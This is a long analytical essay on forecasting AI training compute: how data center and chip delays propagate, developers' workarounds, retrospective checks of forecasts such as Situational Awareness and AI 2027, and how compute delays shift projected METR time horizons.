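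Rented capacity can also disappear at short notice. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), either side could end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice. The companies have since expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), neither side can give notice under the new terms before January 2027, so the earliest exit is in April. A forecaster can count this capacity toward a run that ends by March 2027, but should give it less weight for runs that end later. Elon Musk has already responded to a report that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027 (凤凰网, *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*, 2026).

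Renting existing chips doesn't add to the world's total compute. Colossus 1 was already part of that total before Anthropic took it over, so a forecaster who adds it to Anthropic's stock has to subtract it from SpaceX's. SpaceX does lose the use of those chips. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by November SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from renting out AI compute and had sidelined some of its own AI projects, including the image generator Grok Imagine.

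### Cutting experiments and rationing users

Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 to serve its paying subscribers. Renting capacity for subscribers can still help training, because it frees chips that would otherwise have served them. A developer can also free up chips without renting more, by running fewer experiments or limiting how much customers use its models.

Final training runs take up little of a developer's compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with roughly 10% going to the final runs of released models. For the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were about 12% and 23%. Most of the money went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never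 released.

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference. If a tenth of the R&D half still went to final runs, those runs used about 5% of the company's compute. Suppose a six-month delay halves the total. Keeping the final run at its planned size would then take 10% of what is left, and everything else would shrink by 53%, only slightly more than if the final run were also halved (50%).

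This is harder in practice for two reasons. A run that uses 5% of a year's compute but lasts only three months occupies about 20% of the chips while it runs, or 40% after the delay. Those chips must also be in one place or well connected. Second, chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final run probably accounts for a larger share of operations than of spending.

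The documented cuts have been to inference. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic, before the SpaceX deal, counted peak-hour use more heavily against subscribers' limits. Anthropic dropped the rule for its coding tool on two subscription plans once it had Colossus 1. No developer can ration inference for long without losing customers to its rivals. Cutting experiments is less visible, but it slows algorithmic progress, so training compute can stay on trend while later models turn out worse than expected.

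### Longer runs

A developer with half the planned chips can train for twice as long. The model comes out later, but with all its planned training compute.

The limit of about nine months mentioned earlier comes from progress elsewhere. Suppose a developer has to release a model on a fixed date and keeps the methods and chips it has at the start. An earlier start gives the run more time but worse methods and chips. If these improve at a continuous rate r, the result of a run of length L is proportional to

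L × e^(−rL)

This is highest when L = 1 ÷ r. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and that computing power per dollar improves 1.35x:

L = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

The uncertainty is wide, at 6 to 14 months. On the current trend, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

How much more delay developers can offset by training for longer depends on how long their runs already are. The trend implies runs of about 7.5 months in December 2026. Extending those to 8.6 months would add 15% to training compute, equivalent to about five weeks of growth at 4x a year. But if the largest runs take only four months, in line with the outside estimate given earlier, developers could more than double their length, equivalent to six or seven months of growth.

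Running training for longer reduces a delay most when the developer also uses the late cluster once it opens. Suppose a developer plans a four-month run on a new cluster that is twice as powerful as its old one, and the new cluster opens six months late. If the developer waits, the model is also six months late. If it trains on the old cluster instead, the run takes eight months and the model is four months late. If it starts on the old cluster and moves to the new one when it opens, the model is only three months late, because the old cluster completes three quarters of the run in six months and the new one finishes the rest in a month. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through a run with some engineering effort. However, nobody else in the company can use the old cluster for those six months.

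### Training across several sites

If no single site is large enough, a developer can link several. In the usual method, each site trains a copy of the model on its own part of the data. After every step, the sites exchange their updates so all the copies stay identical.

Splitting a training run between sites is worthwhile only if the connection between them is fast enough. For a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, an update at two bytes per parameter is two terabytes. A link that carries 10 terabits a second in each direction can exchange the updates in 1.6 seconds. If each site takes 10 seconds to compute a step, two equal sites together do about 1.7 times the work of one. If the link is ten times slower, the exchange takes 16 seconds and the two sites do only 0.8 times the work of one. Developers can reduce this loss by shrinking the updates or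 sending them while the next calculations are running.

SpaceX ran into this problem before it rented out Colossus 1. According to a Bloomberg report summarized in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), the company had planned to train Grok models on three campuses at once, but the links between Colossus 1 and two sites more than 10 miles away were too slow, partly because the network equipment was old. The distance itself was hardly the obstacle, since light travels 10 miles through optical fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Google has had more success, and its 2023 technical report on Gemini describes training the largest version across several data centers.

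I'd therefore allow for multi-site training only where the developer has built fast links between its sites or has trained across sites before. Otherwise, I wouldn't count two 1 GW campuses as a 2 GW cluster. Even perfect links don't add chips, so once a training run uses all of a developer's large sites, it can grow only as fast as the developer's total stock of chips.

### Older chips and other suppliers

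When a new chip is late, buyers can install more of the old one. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were about three months late, went on sale around the end of 2024. xAI kept building Colossus 1 with the previous generation, Hopper. The site had about 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 Hopper chips by February 2025, and it didn't add its first 30,000 Blackwells until July.

OpenAI's fleet probably followed a similar path. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates from Nvidia's sales that the fleet had about 1.5 Hopper chips for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. Each Blackwell counts for about 2.5 H100e, so Blackwells still provided over 60% of the two generations' combined computing power. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, a later Blackwell model, the B300, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue by January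 2026 and the H100 less than 10%, so the stopgap had ended by then.

Developers can install older chips when new ones are delayed, but older chips do less work per watt. Hopper chips need about 1,450 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent (H100e), while Blackwell chips need about 830. A site that fills its power capacity with Hoppers therefore has 43% less compute than planned. That is much better than an empty building during a three-month delay, but the shortfall continues after the Blackwells arrive unless the site has spare power or the owner removes working chips.

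Blackwell's problems also affected construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Core Scientific blamed part of the delay at its Texas campus on having to redesign the site after changes to Nvidia's GB200 system. Adding the full building delay to the chip delay would double-count the time when they overlap.

A second supplier gives more lasting protection. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's, and Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's IT power at the end of 2025. Trainium2 provides about a quarter less computing power per megawatt than Anthropic's other chips, but a design flaw at Nvidia would leave much of the company's expansion unaffected.

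However, different chips are hard to combine in one training run. Colossus 1's mix of generations was another reason SpaceX gave up on using it for Grok. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast ones wait for the slow ones at each step. With equal numbers of Hoppers and Blackwells, this wastes more than 40% of their combined speed. Developers can give faster chips more work, but using the mismatched ones for inference is simpler. Older or different chips therefore add more to a developer's total compute than to its largest run.

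### On-site power and temporary buildings

In several US cities a new grid connection now takes seven to ten years, so developers increasingly supply their own power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers, compared with the little over 10 GW that all the AI chips in the world needed at the start of the year.

Developers who build on-site power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection have to wait for generators instead. Several major makers of power equipment, including GE Vernova, are booked three to four years ahead on their main product lines, and buyers pay 10% to 15% up front to hold a place, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Gas plants also need air permits and pipelines, which have held up Stargate's New Mexico site. An on-site plant should shorten the expected delay only if the developer has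 the equipment, fuel and permits for it.

Developers save time on buildings in similar ways. xAI reused a factory, Meta put up tents, and others order prefabricated modules or buy transformers before finishing the site design. These methods get the shell built faster, but Meta still had to wait for power after its tents were finished.

Temporary equipment can also cause a second, smaller delay when the owner replaces it. In September 2025, workers at Colossus 1 removed some of the original chillers while large cooling towers were being installed. Epoch AI estimates that the site's usable compute fell by about a quarter, from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e, and didn't recover until around November. A projection that counts a fast-built site at full capacity from the day it opens will miss such interruptions.

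### The largest of several projects

The largest cluster available on a given date could come from any of several projects. If the project expected to be largest is late, the next largest takes its place, and the loss is only the difference in size between them.

For example, QTS Cedar Rapids is due to set the next record, 3.5 million H100e, in mid-November 2027, and Hyperion is due to pass it with 4.1 million in the first quarter of 2028. If Cedar Rapids slips by four months but Hyperion opens on January 1, the world still gets a site of more than 3.5 million H100e only six weeks later than planned. That site would arrive the full four months late only if Hyperion slipped too. If only Hyperion slips, Cedar Rapids keeps the record, with about 15% less compute than Hyperion would have had.

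The same reasoning works with probabilities. Suppose a developer needs one new 1 GW site and each candidate has a 50% chance of opening six months late.

| Candidates | Chance that all are late | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 50% | 3.0 months |
| Three sites, independent delays | 12.5% | 0.75 months |
| Three sites, partly shared cause | 32% | 1.9 months |

In the last row, there is a 30% chance of a shortage that delays all three sites. Without a shortage, each site has a 29% chance of being late, which keeps the overall risk of delay at any one site at 50%. The shared shortage removes about half the benefit of having three sites.

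Shared causes of delay are common in this industry. Most projects depend on the same few suppliers of chips, packaging and memory, and a shortage of gas turbines or a fall in the stock market would affect many sites at once. Local causes, such as a failed air permit or an inexperienced builder, usually affect just one site. Large companies guard against local delays by holding land in several places, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say these companies often quietly drop a troubled site and build elsewhere.

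The set of projects that the maximum covers should depend on the forecast. A forecast of the largest training run anywhere should include every developer's sites, while a forecast for Meta should include only Meta's own sites and those it could realistically rent. Someone extending the past trend in record sizes shouldn't apply this discount, because every earlier record was also the largest of several projects.

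### Workarounds that run out

Some of these methods will be available again at the next delay, while others leave less room each time.

| Workaround | Available again? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of world compute | Less each time | Other users' contracts, and finally 100% |
| Renting from a rival | While the rival has chips to spare | Short notice periods; no gain for the world |
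| Fewer experiments, rationed inference | Only after restoring them | Slower research and lost customers |
| Longer runs | No, once at the limit | About nine months |
| Linking sites | When new sites open | The developer's total stock |
| Older or other chips | Yes, in each generation | Packaging, memory and site power |
| On-site power, temporary buildings | Yes | Equipment queues, fuel and permits |
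| Spare sites | Yes | Shared causes |

A forecaster can shorten every expected delay to account for the methods developers can repeat. If sites open six months late but developers typically recover two of those months by using older chips and on-site power, the correction is four months, both now and in 2030. The other methods can be used up, so relying on them during one delay leaves less to offset later ones.

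The reserve might last roughly three years, until early 2030. This assumes a developer can still double its share of world compute, double the fraction of its own compute that goes to the largest run, and lengthen runs from 7.5 to 8.6 months, which together raise training compute 4.6-fold. If the world's compute grows 2.5x a year and the developer wants its largest run to grow 4x a year, it has to draw on the reserve by a factor of 1.6 every year. Once the reserve is used up, growth drops to 2.5x a year.

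If the world's supply slips by six months, making up for the missing 37% uses another factor of 1.6, which is a year's worth. The developer's runs stay on trend in 2027 and 2028, but growth slows in early 2029 instead of early 2030. For a projection that ends in 2028, the right correction for this delay could be close to zero. For one that runs to 2031, the correction is to leave the early years unchanged and start the slower growth a year earlier.

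## Checking past forecasts for errors in both directions

Adjusting a forecast for delay lowers it, which helps only if the forecast was too high. From 2023 to 2025, most forecasts of total AI supply were too low. Analysts repeatedly underestimated how many AI chips the industry would make and how much the largest technology companies would spend on them, so lowering these forecasts for delay would have made them less accurate. Forecasts for individual data centers and companies were more often too high.

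### Spending, chips and packaging from 2023 to 2025

Forecasts of capital spending are the easiest to check, because companies report their spending every quarter. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts' estimates implied that the hyperscalers would spend about 20% more that year. Spending grew by more than 50% in both years, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives totals of $154 billion for 2023, $241 billion for 2024 and $416 billion for 2025. Growth of 20% would have meant $185 billion in 2024 and $289 billion in 2025, so the companies spent about 30% more than expected in 2024 and 44% more in 2025.

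Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* reports that spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose 66% in 2025, compared with 73% in Vanguard's series. Both figures are more than three times the consensus.

Extending the past trend wouldn't have helped in January 2024. Vanguard's totals had grown about 17% a year since 2020 and had slipped slightly in 2023, so a trend line would have been no higher than the analysts' estimate. By 2026 the trend worked better. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found growth of 70% a year and extended it to $770 billion in 2026, above what companies and analysts were projecting. In February 2026, Epoch AI used the trend to project $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the companies spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), though this was an easy test because the quarter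 had already begun. Analysts had to raise their 2026 estimate from $527 billion in December 2025 to more than $700 billion by July.

Forecasts of chip sales missed by more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100 and H200 chips in the first quarter of 2023, 422,000 in the fourth, and 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) describes a forecast from June 2023, early in this rise, that put worldwide sales of AI computing chips at $43 billion in 2023 and $125 billion in 2027, or growth of about 31% a year. In the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year (ending April 2026), Nvidia alone reported $75.2 billion of data center revenue, a rate of about $300 billion a year. Nvidia's figure also includes networking and complete systems, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

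The packaging forecasts of 2023 underestimated both supply and demand. In August 2023, according to Bajarin, market researchers forecast that the industry's capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method, would rise from about 15,000 wafers a month to between 25,000 and 30,000 in 2025, with little chance of a shortage after 2024. By January 2025, a later forecast had TSMC passing 80,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, about three times the earlier figure. But demand grew even faster than supply, and in July 2026 TSMC still described packaging as tight enough to limit its customers' growth.

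Bajarin's comparisons are more useful as leads than as proof. He doesn't name most of the original forecasters, so readers can't check their forecasts. His firm, Creative Strategies, sells market research, and he ends by asking whether analysts are still not optimistic enough. The 80,000-wafer figure is also a later forecast rather than a measured result. Still, it is hard to doubt that the forecasts were too low. Dean cites reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory capacity each grew 2.5x in 2024, while the 2023 forecast implied growth of about 1.5x for packaging.

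Packaging, memory, chip sales and capital spending all beat their forecasts because demand for AI grew faster than almost anyone expected. A forecaster should treat these misses as one large surprise rather than four separate signs that supply forecasts are always too low.

### What extra money could and couldn't speed up

A supplier's roadmap is partly a forecast of demand. When TSMC expected demand for AI chips to grow about 50% a year, it planned to expand packaging by 1.6x a year through 2026. It could have expanded faster, but building too many packaging lines would have left it with idle equipment if orders fell.

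Unexpected demand changes that calculation. Buyers who are short of chips offer higher prices, and some pay in advance, which gives the supplier money for new equipment and moves part of the risk to the customer. A packaging or memory company can then add machines to existing buildings or convert production lines that made other products. Bajarin notes that high-bandwidth memory took over capacity that would otherwise have gone to ordinary memory. These changes are quick enough for high demand one year to raise supply the next.

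Building a fab takes years, so high prices in 2023 couldn't lead to new fabs by 2025. AI chip production grew anyway because AI chips used only a few percent of TSMC's most relevant wafer capacity in 2023. Dean also cites reports that these production lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. TSMC could therefore make many more AI chips while expanding its total capacity by only about 15% a year.

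This reserve shrinks every year. Dean calculated that AI chips would use up to about 40% of the 2023 capacity by 2027 if their production doubled annually. One more doubling would bring that to 80%, and another would require new fabs. Dean therefore expected growth in chip production to drop from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year after 2027. With chips improving 1.35x a year, new computing power would then grow about 1.7x a year instead of 2.2x.

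Extra spending speeds up grid connections even less, because a developer who pays for a transmission line still has to wait for land, permits and a place in the queue. On-site generators also have long order backlogs.

Spending forecasts can also be too low because prices rise. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the main complaint on hyperscalers' earnings calls changed from a lack of capacity to soaring component costs. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) adds that memory shortages were forcing companies to raise their spending plans. If shortages raise all prices by 20%, a company that spends 20% more than forecast gets no extra computing power.

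Memory is the clearest case. A forecast published in 2024 put sales of the two main kinds of memory, DRAM and NAND, at $214 billion in 2026. Bajarin now expects $550 billion to $570 billion, more than twice his estimate for 2025. Chip makers can't double memory output in a year, so most of the increase has to come from higher prices. For semiconductors as a whole, he expects the number of chips sold to rise only 25% to 30% between 2025 and 2028 while the average price nearly triples. Raising a compute forecast in line with memory revenue would therefore greatly overestimate supply.

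### Situational Awareness after two years

The table in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) shows the largest training cluster growing from 100,000 H100e in 2024 to 1 million in 2026, which implies about 320,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's satellite-based records allow a direct check of data center size.

After one year, the forecast was almost exactly right. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site reached 300,000 H100e on June 23, 2025.

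Whether the largest site had reached 1 million H100e after two years depends on the week chosen. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) graded the essay's forecasts separately from its political claims, using evidence up to May 21, 2026. Epoch AI currently estimates that the largest site on that date had about 690,000 H100e, well short of 1 million. Less than four weeks later, Colossus 2 had grown to 946 MW of IT power, which Epoch AI now estimates was equivalent to 1.475 million H100e.

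The rest of the 2026 row has held up too. Aschenbrenner expected the cluster to need 1 GW and cost tens of billions of dollars. In November, Epoch AI put New Carlisle at 1,037 MW of IT power, and it estimates that the site cost $39 billion. Lowering the 2026 row to account for construction delays would have made it less accurate, even though New Carlisle and Colossus 2 both passed 1 GW of facility power later than Epoch AI had expected. Aschenbrenner's dates came from a trend that already included ordinary delays.

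These checks cover data centers, but Aschenbrenner forecast training clusters. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so the site isn't one cluster working on one model. A million H100e running for 90 days at 40% utilization would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, used about 5 × 10²⁶, a sixth of that. Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them, but the largest publicly known run used much less compute than the largest site could supply in 90 days.

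The 2028 row looks likely to be less accurate than the 2026 row. It lists 10 million H100e and 10 GW. The largest site that Epoch AI expects in 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 4.5 million H100e and about 2.3 GW of IT power. At Aschenbrenner's growth rate, the site would be about eight months behind on computing power and 15 months behind on electricity. The electricity gap is larger because he assumed that chips would never become more efficient. Linking several campuses could close part of the gap in computing power, but a forecaster using this table should still leave the 2026 row unchanged and lower the 2028 row.

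Aschenbrenner's forecast for total spending was too low. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, but the consensus for the largest companies alone is now over $700 billion. His forecast for the largest site was about right, and his forecast for the largest known training run was too high.

### AI 2027 after its first year

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions from its AI 2027 scenario. For each of 15 quantitative predictions, it estimated how fast the world had moved relative to the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports an overall pace of 58% to 66% of the scenario's.

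That figure is a weak guide to compute because it averages over categories of prediction, which include benchmark scores, company valuations and how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project averaged by category so that the seven compute predictions, out of 15 in total, wouldn't dominate the result. When it weighted all 15 predictions equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. It found compute growth "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run.

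Outside data support this self-assessment. Dean's compute forecast, published with the scenario in April 2025, predicted that the world's stock would reach 18 million H100e by the end of the year. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million H100e sold by then, so the world was almost two months ahead of the forecast. The forecast was further off on growth, because Dean's estimate for the end of 2024 was probably too high. Epoch AI found that the stock roughly tripled during 2025, so chip makers must have sold about 13 million H100e that year, while Dean forecast 11 million.

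The forecast for 2026 also looks low. If the stock grows 2.6x this year, the latest annual rate Epoch AI reports, it will end the year at over 50 million H100e, not the 40 million Dean forecast. It would then need to grow only about 2x in 2027 to reach his 100 million.

Misreading the overall grade would have done real damage here. Suppose someone had slowed Dean's growth to 65% of its pace from March 2025, when the stock was 10 million:

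10 million × 2.25^(0.65 × 0.75) ≈ 15 million H100e

That is a quarter below the 20.2 million sold by the end of the year, while Dean's original number was only 11% below it.

A delay correction would have helped if the forecast was about chips in operation, because Dean's 18 million includes no time for installation. If installation takes one quarter, an estimated 16 million chips were running. Taking three months of growth off the forecast gives 14.7 million, which is closer to that estimate than 18 million is. If installation takes two quarters, the estimate is 12 million, which matches the forecast with six months of growth taken off.

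Dean's forecast for the world was slightly too low, and his company forecasts had mixed results. His growth rate for the leading company would have taken OpenAI from 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to about 1.6 million a year later. Epoch AI later estimated 1.74 million, with a range that includes Dean's figure. For xAI, he expected 1.3 million H100e of new capacity in 2025, based on the company's announcement that it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers. Added to the 200,000 it already had, that would have made 1.5 million, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI had only 620,000 at the end of 2025. Its two Memphis sites reached 1.5 million around the middle of June 2026, five or six months later than Dean forecast.

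The largest training run is the only compute measure that may have fallen behind AI 2027's forecast. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. It stressed that this guess was extremely uncertain because developers disclose so little.

Late construction probably wasn't the main reason the largest training run was smaller than forecast. By late December 2025, New Carlisle had about 470,000 H100e, which could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, three times the estimate for Grok 4. Developers evidently had other uses for their chips, such as experiments and serving customers. A forecaster who lowered the projected size of the largest run to account for construction delays would have been closer to the truth, but for the wrong reason. The same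 correction would make the projection too low once a developer used a whole site for one run.

### How forecasters changed their methods

Forecasts now include an explicit slowdown in the growth of training compute. The AI Futures Project expects this slowdown, and its newer model has a term for it. Readers can run the model with and without the term to see how much it changes the result.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), which accompanies another AI scenario, applies the same idea to the world's total. It projects that growth in AI compute will slow from about 2.2x a year now to 1.25x by 2031, when the total will reach around 370 GW. If growth in the last year is 1.25x, the total for 2030 would be just under 300 GW, about a third less than the 435 GW that the AI Futures Project projected in 2025.

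The main reason is a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Europe 2031 assumes around 700 of them by 2031, enough to make chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards if they made nothing else. Growing from today's 30 GW to 370 GW would use 39% to 44% of that. The forecast therefore already allows for slow fab construction, so lowering it again because fabs take years to build would count the same limit twice.

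The starting point of Europe 2031 deserves some suspicion. Europe 2031 says growth has already slowed from 3.4x a year historically to 2.2x today. As with Epoch AI's figures for the total stock, part of that drop comes from the small initial base and not from any bottleneck.

Forecasters have also changed how they collect data. Until November 2025, Epoch AI tracked large AI clusters mainly through company statements and news reports. Its Frontier Data Centers Hub then added satellite images and permits. Epoch AI also published dates for individual sites, so outsiders could later check the dates.

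Satellite tracking is much better for measuring individual sites than total capacity. It leaves out thousands of smaller installations, and in March 2026 Epoch AI's database covered only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity. For the total, Epoch AI relies on chip sales, which it estimates largely from the revenue of companies such as Nvidia and Broadcom. These sales data include chips that don't yet have a building.

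Published revisions are the third change, and they can matter as much as a construction delay. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) had 404 entries by early November. On October 30, Epoch AI cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100e to 2.25 million because it now expects the site to use fewer of Nvidia's Rubin chips and more of the older B300s. The cut equals about five months of growth in the size of the largest site, though the entry lists no change to the opening date. Cedar Rapids had been projected to bring the record size to within about two months of its trend in November 2027. With 2.25 million H100e, it would leave the record about seven months behind, and the return to trend would depend on Meta's Hyperion.

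A revision log is useful only if readers know what its entries mean. Epoch AI generates its log automatically from its database. One entry records that Abilene's compute rose to just over 1 million H100e on November 1, the date Epoch AI had estimated in advance for the last two buildings. That entry may show only that the estimated date has passed, not that anyone has seen the buildings running.

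### Matching the correction to the quantity

Converting errors in wafers, dollars and chips into months of growth makes them easier to compare. In the table, "too late" means that the industry reached the forecast level before the forecast date.

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Outcome or later estimate | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging forecast, August 2023 | CoWoS wafers a month in 2025 | 25,000 to 30,000 | Over 80,000 | 16 to 19 months too late |
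| Analysts' consensus, January 2025 | Growth in hyperscaler spending in 2025 | About 20% | 66% to 73% | 7 to 8 months too late |
| Dean, April 2025 | World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20.2 million sold | 2 months too late |
| Dean, April 2025 | xAI's stock, end of 2025 | 1.5 million H100e | 0.62 million | 5 to 6 months too early |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | Sites over 1 GW by July 2026 | 5, one of them borderline | 2 | 2 to 14 months too early, by site |

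Forecast errors for totals differ from those for single projects because a project can finish years late but can't open much before its building is ready. A total also includes projects nobody had announced at the time of the forecast, and chips meant for a delayed site can go to another.

A correction should therefore come from past errors in forecasting the same quantity. A forecast of when Hyperion will open should be adjusted using past delays at other large sites. A forecast of one company's stock of compute needs a deduction if it relies on the company's announcements, but the deduction should be reduced by any capacity the company can rent elsewhere. The record since 2023 does not support a deduction from forecasts of worldwide chip sales over the next year, and construction delays are mostly irrelevant to those sales. Forecasts of the largest training run need their own correction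 because its size also depends on how developers choose to use their chips.

Past underestimates of total supply don't justify raising today's forecasts by a similar amount. Forecasters have already responded to those errors. Dean, for example, deliberately assumed faster raw growth in packaging than TSMC had announced, and his forecast for 2025 was off by only two months. The conditions that allowed supply to exceed forecasts have also weakened. AI chips have used up much of the spare wafer capacity, and the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was 13% lower in early 2026 than a year before, according to Platformonomics. A forecaster looking beyond 2027 has better reasons than anyone had in 2023 to expect slower growth in total supply.

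The gap between chips sold and chips running is the best sign that delays at individual sites are affecting total computing capacity. In late 2025 the investment firm Sequoia Capital (2025) predicted that 2026 would be a "Year of Delays", and suggested watching whether hyperscalers began storing new chips in warehouses instead of installing them. Many sites did run late in 2026, but sales of computing power kept growing about 2.5x a year. Sales figures alone can't show whether chips are waiting to be installed. At that growth rate, if the average wait for installation grew from one quarter to two, running capacity would be about a fifth lower with the same chip sales.

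## Carrying a compute delay into forecasts of AI capability

Most people who use compute projections want to know when AI systems will be able to do certain kinds of work. A one-year delay in chips can push that date back by a few months, a year or several years, depending on what else drives progress and whether that slows down too.

### Effective compute

Developers keep finding methods that train equally good models with fewer operations. Forecasters combine this progress with hardware growth in one measure:

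effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method needs a third of the operations to reach the same performance, algorithmic efficiency triples, and a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP matches one of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the old method. With training compute growing 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency growing 3x, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 12x a year.

Suppose a model gains some ability once its effective compute passes a threshold. If chips arrive a year late but algorithms improve on schedule, effective compute is a quarter of the old projection. At 12x a year, making up a factor of four takes

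ln 4 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.56 years, or about 7 months

The same calculation works for other growth rates. In this example, compute provides 56% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so the forecast date moves by 56% of the hardware delay.

Late chips can also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute, the date would move by the full year.

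A one-time compute delay postpones a capability by no more than the delay's own length if everything else at least holds steady. When the late chips arrive, the developer has the compute it had planned, plus whatever its researchers learned while waiting. A one-year delay can postpone the capability by more than a year only if something else happens on a fixed date. Suppose limited funding slows compute growth from 4x to 1.7x a year at the end of 2028. A developer that has lost a year of fast growth by then has to make it up at the slower rate. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, this takes ln 4 ÷ ln 1.7, or 2.6 years. If funding instead becomes limiting when spending reaches a certain level, the slowdown also starts a year later, and the capability arrives only one year late.

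A two-year delay doubles all these figures, as long as both lost years come before the slowdown.

### Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by time horizon. It times skilled professionals on software tasks, has AI models try the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, and a model usually finishes the tasks several times faster than a person. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

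Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to that trend if compute growth slowed. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so the first equation makes the time horizon depend only on effective compute. In the second, E is the compute used for experiments. Dividing that equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. Better algorithms are harder to improve, so progress slows unless experiments keep getting more compute. After a while, the two effects balance:

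growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Growth here is on a logarithmic scale, so half of 4x a year is 2x. Let γ be the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, both rates can be steady only if γ stayed constant, which makes F a power law. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons, so they double every 14 months instead of every seven.

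Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β. With those values, doubling training compute alone lengthens the time horizon by 37%, and doubling experiment compute as well eventually brings the gain to about 85%. One workaround described earlier is to protect the final training run by cutting experiments. A developer that halved its experiment compute to do this would eventually have a time horizon 26% shorter than planned, compared with 46% if it also halved training compute.

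#### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line on a log-log plot of time horizon against compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which come in several sizes. They mostly estimated time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. The Llama models were also tested on METR's tasks, though less carefully than in METR's usual evaluations.

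The fit uses one slope for 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. Compute explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for those levels (R² = 0.906). The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because all the Llama models were trained on the same amount of text. Correcting for that raised the R² to 0.949.

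The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it tests only the first equation. Algorithms are the same within a family, so the data can't show whether late chips would slow the search for better algorithms. That second link extends a seven-month delay to a full year.

#### Projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute using OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, which follows the old growth trend until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that growth would continue at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030.

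In this projection, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than under the old trend. More distant milestones are delayed more, as with compute milestones. If compute growth halves, each remaining doubling takes seven extra months, so a milestone seven doublings away arrives about four years late.

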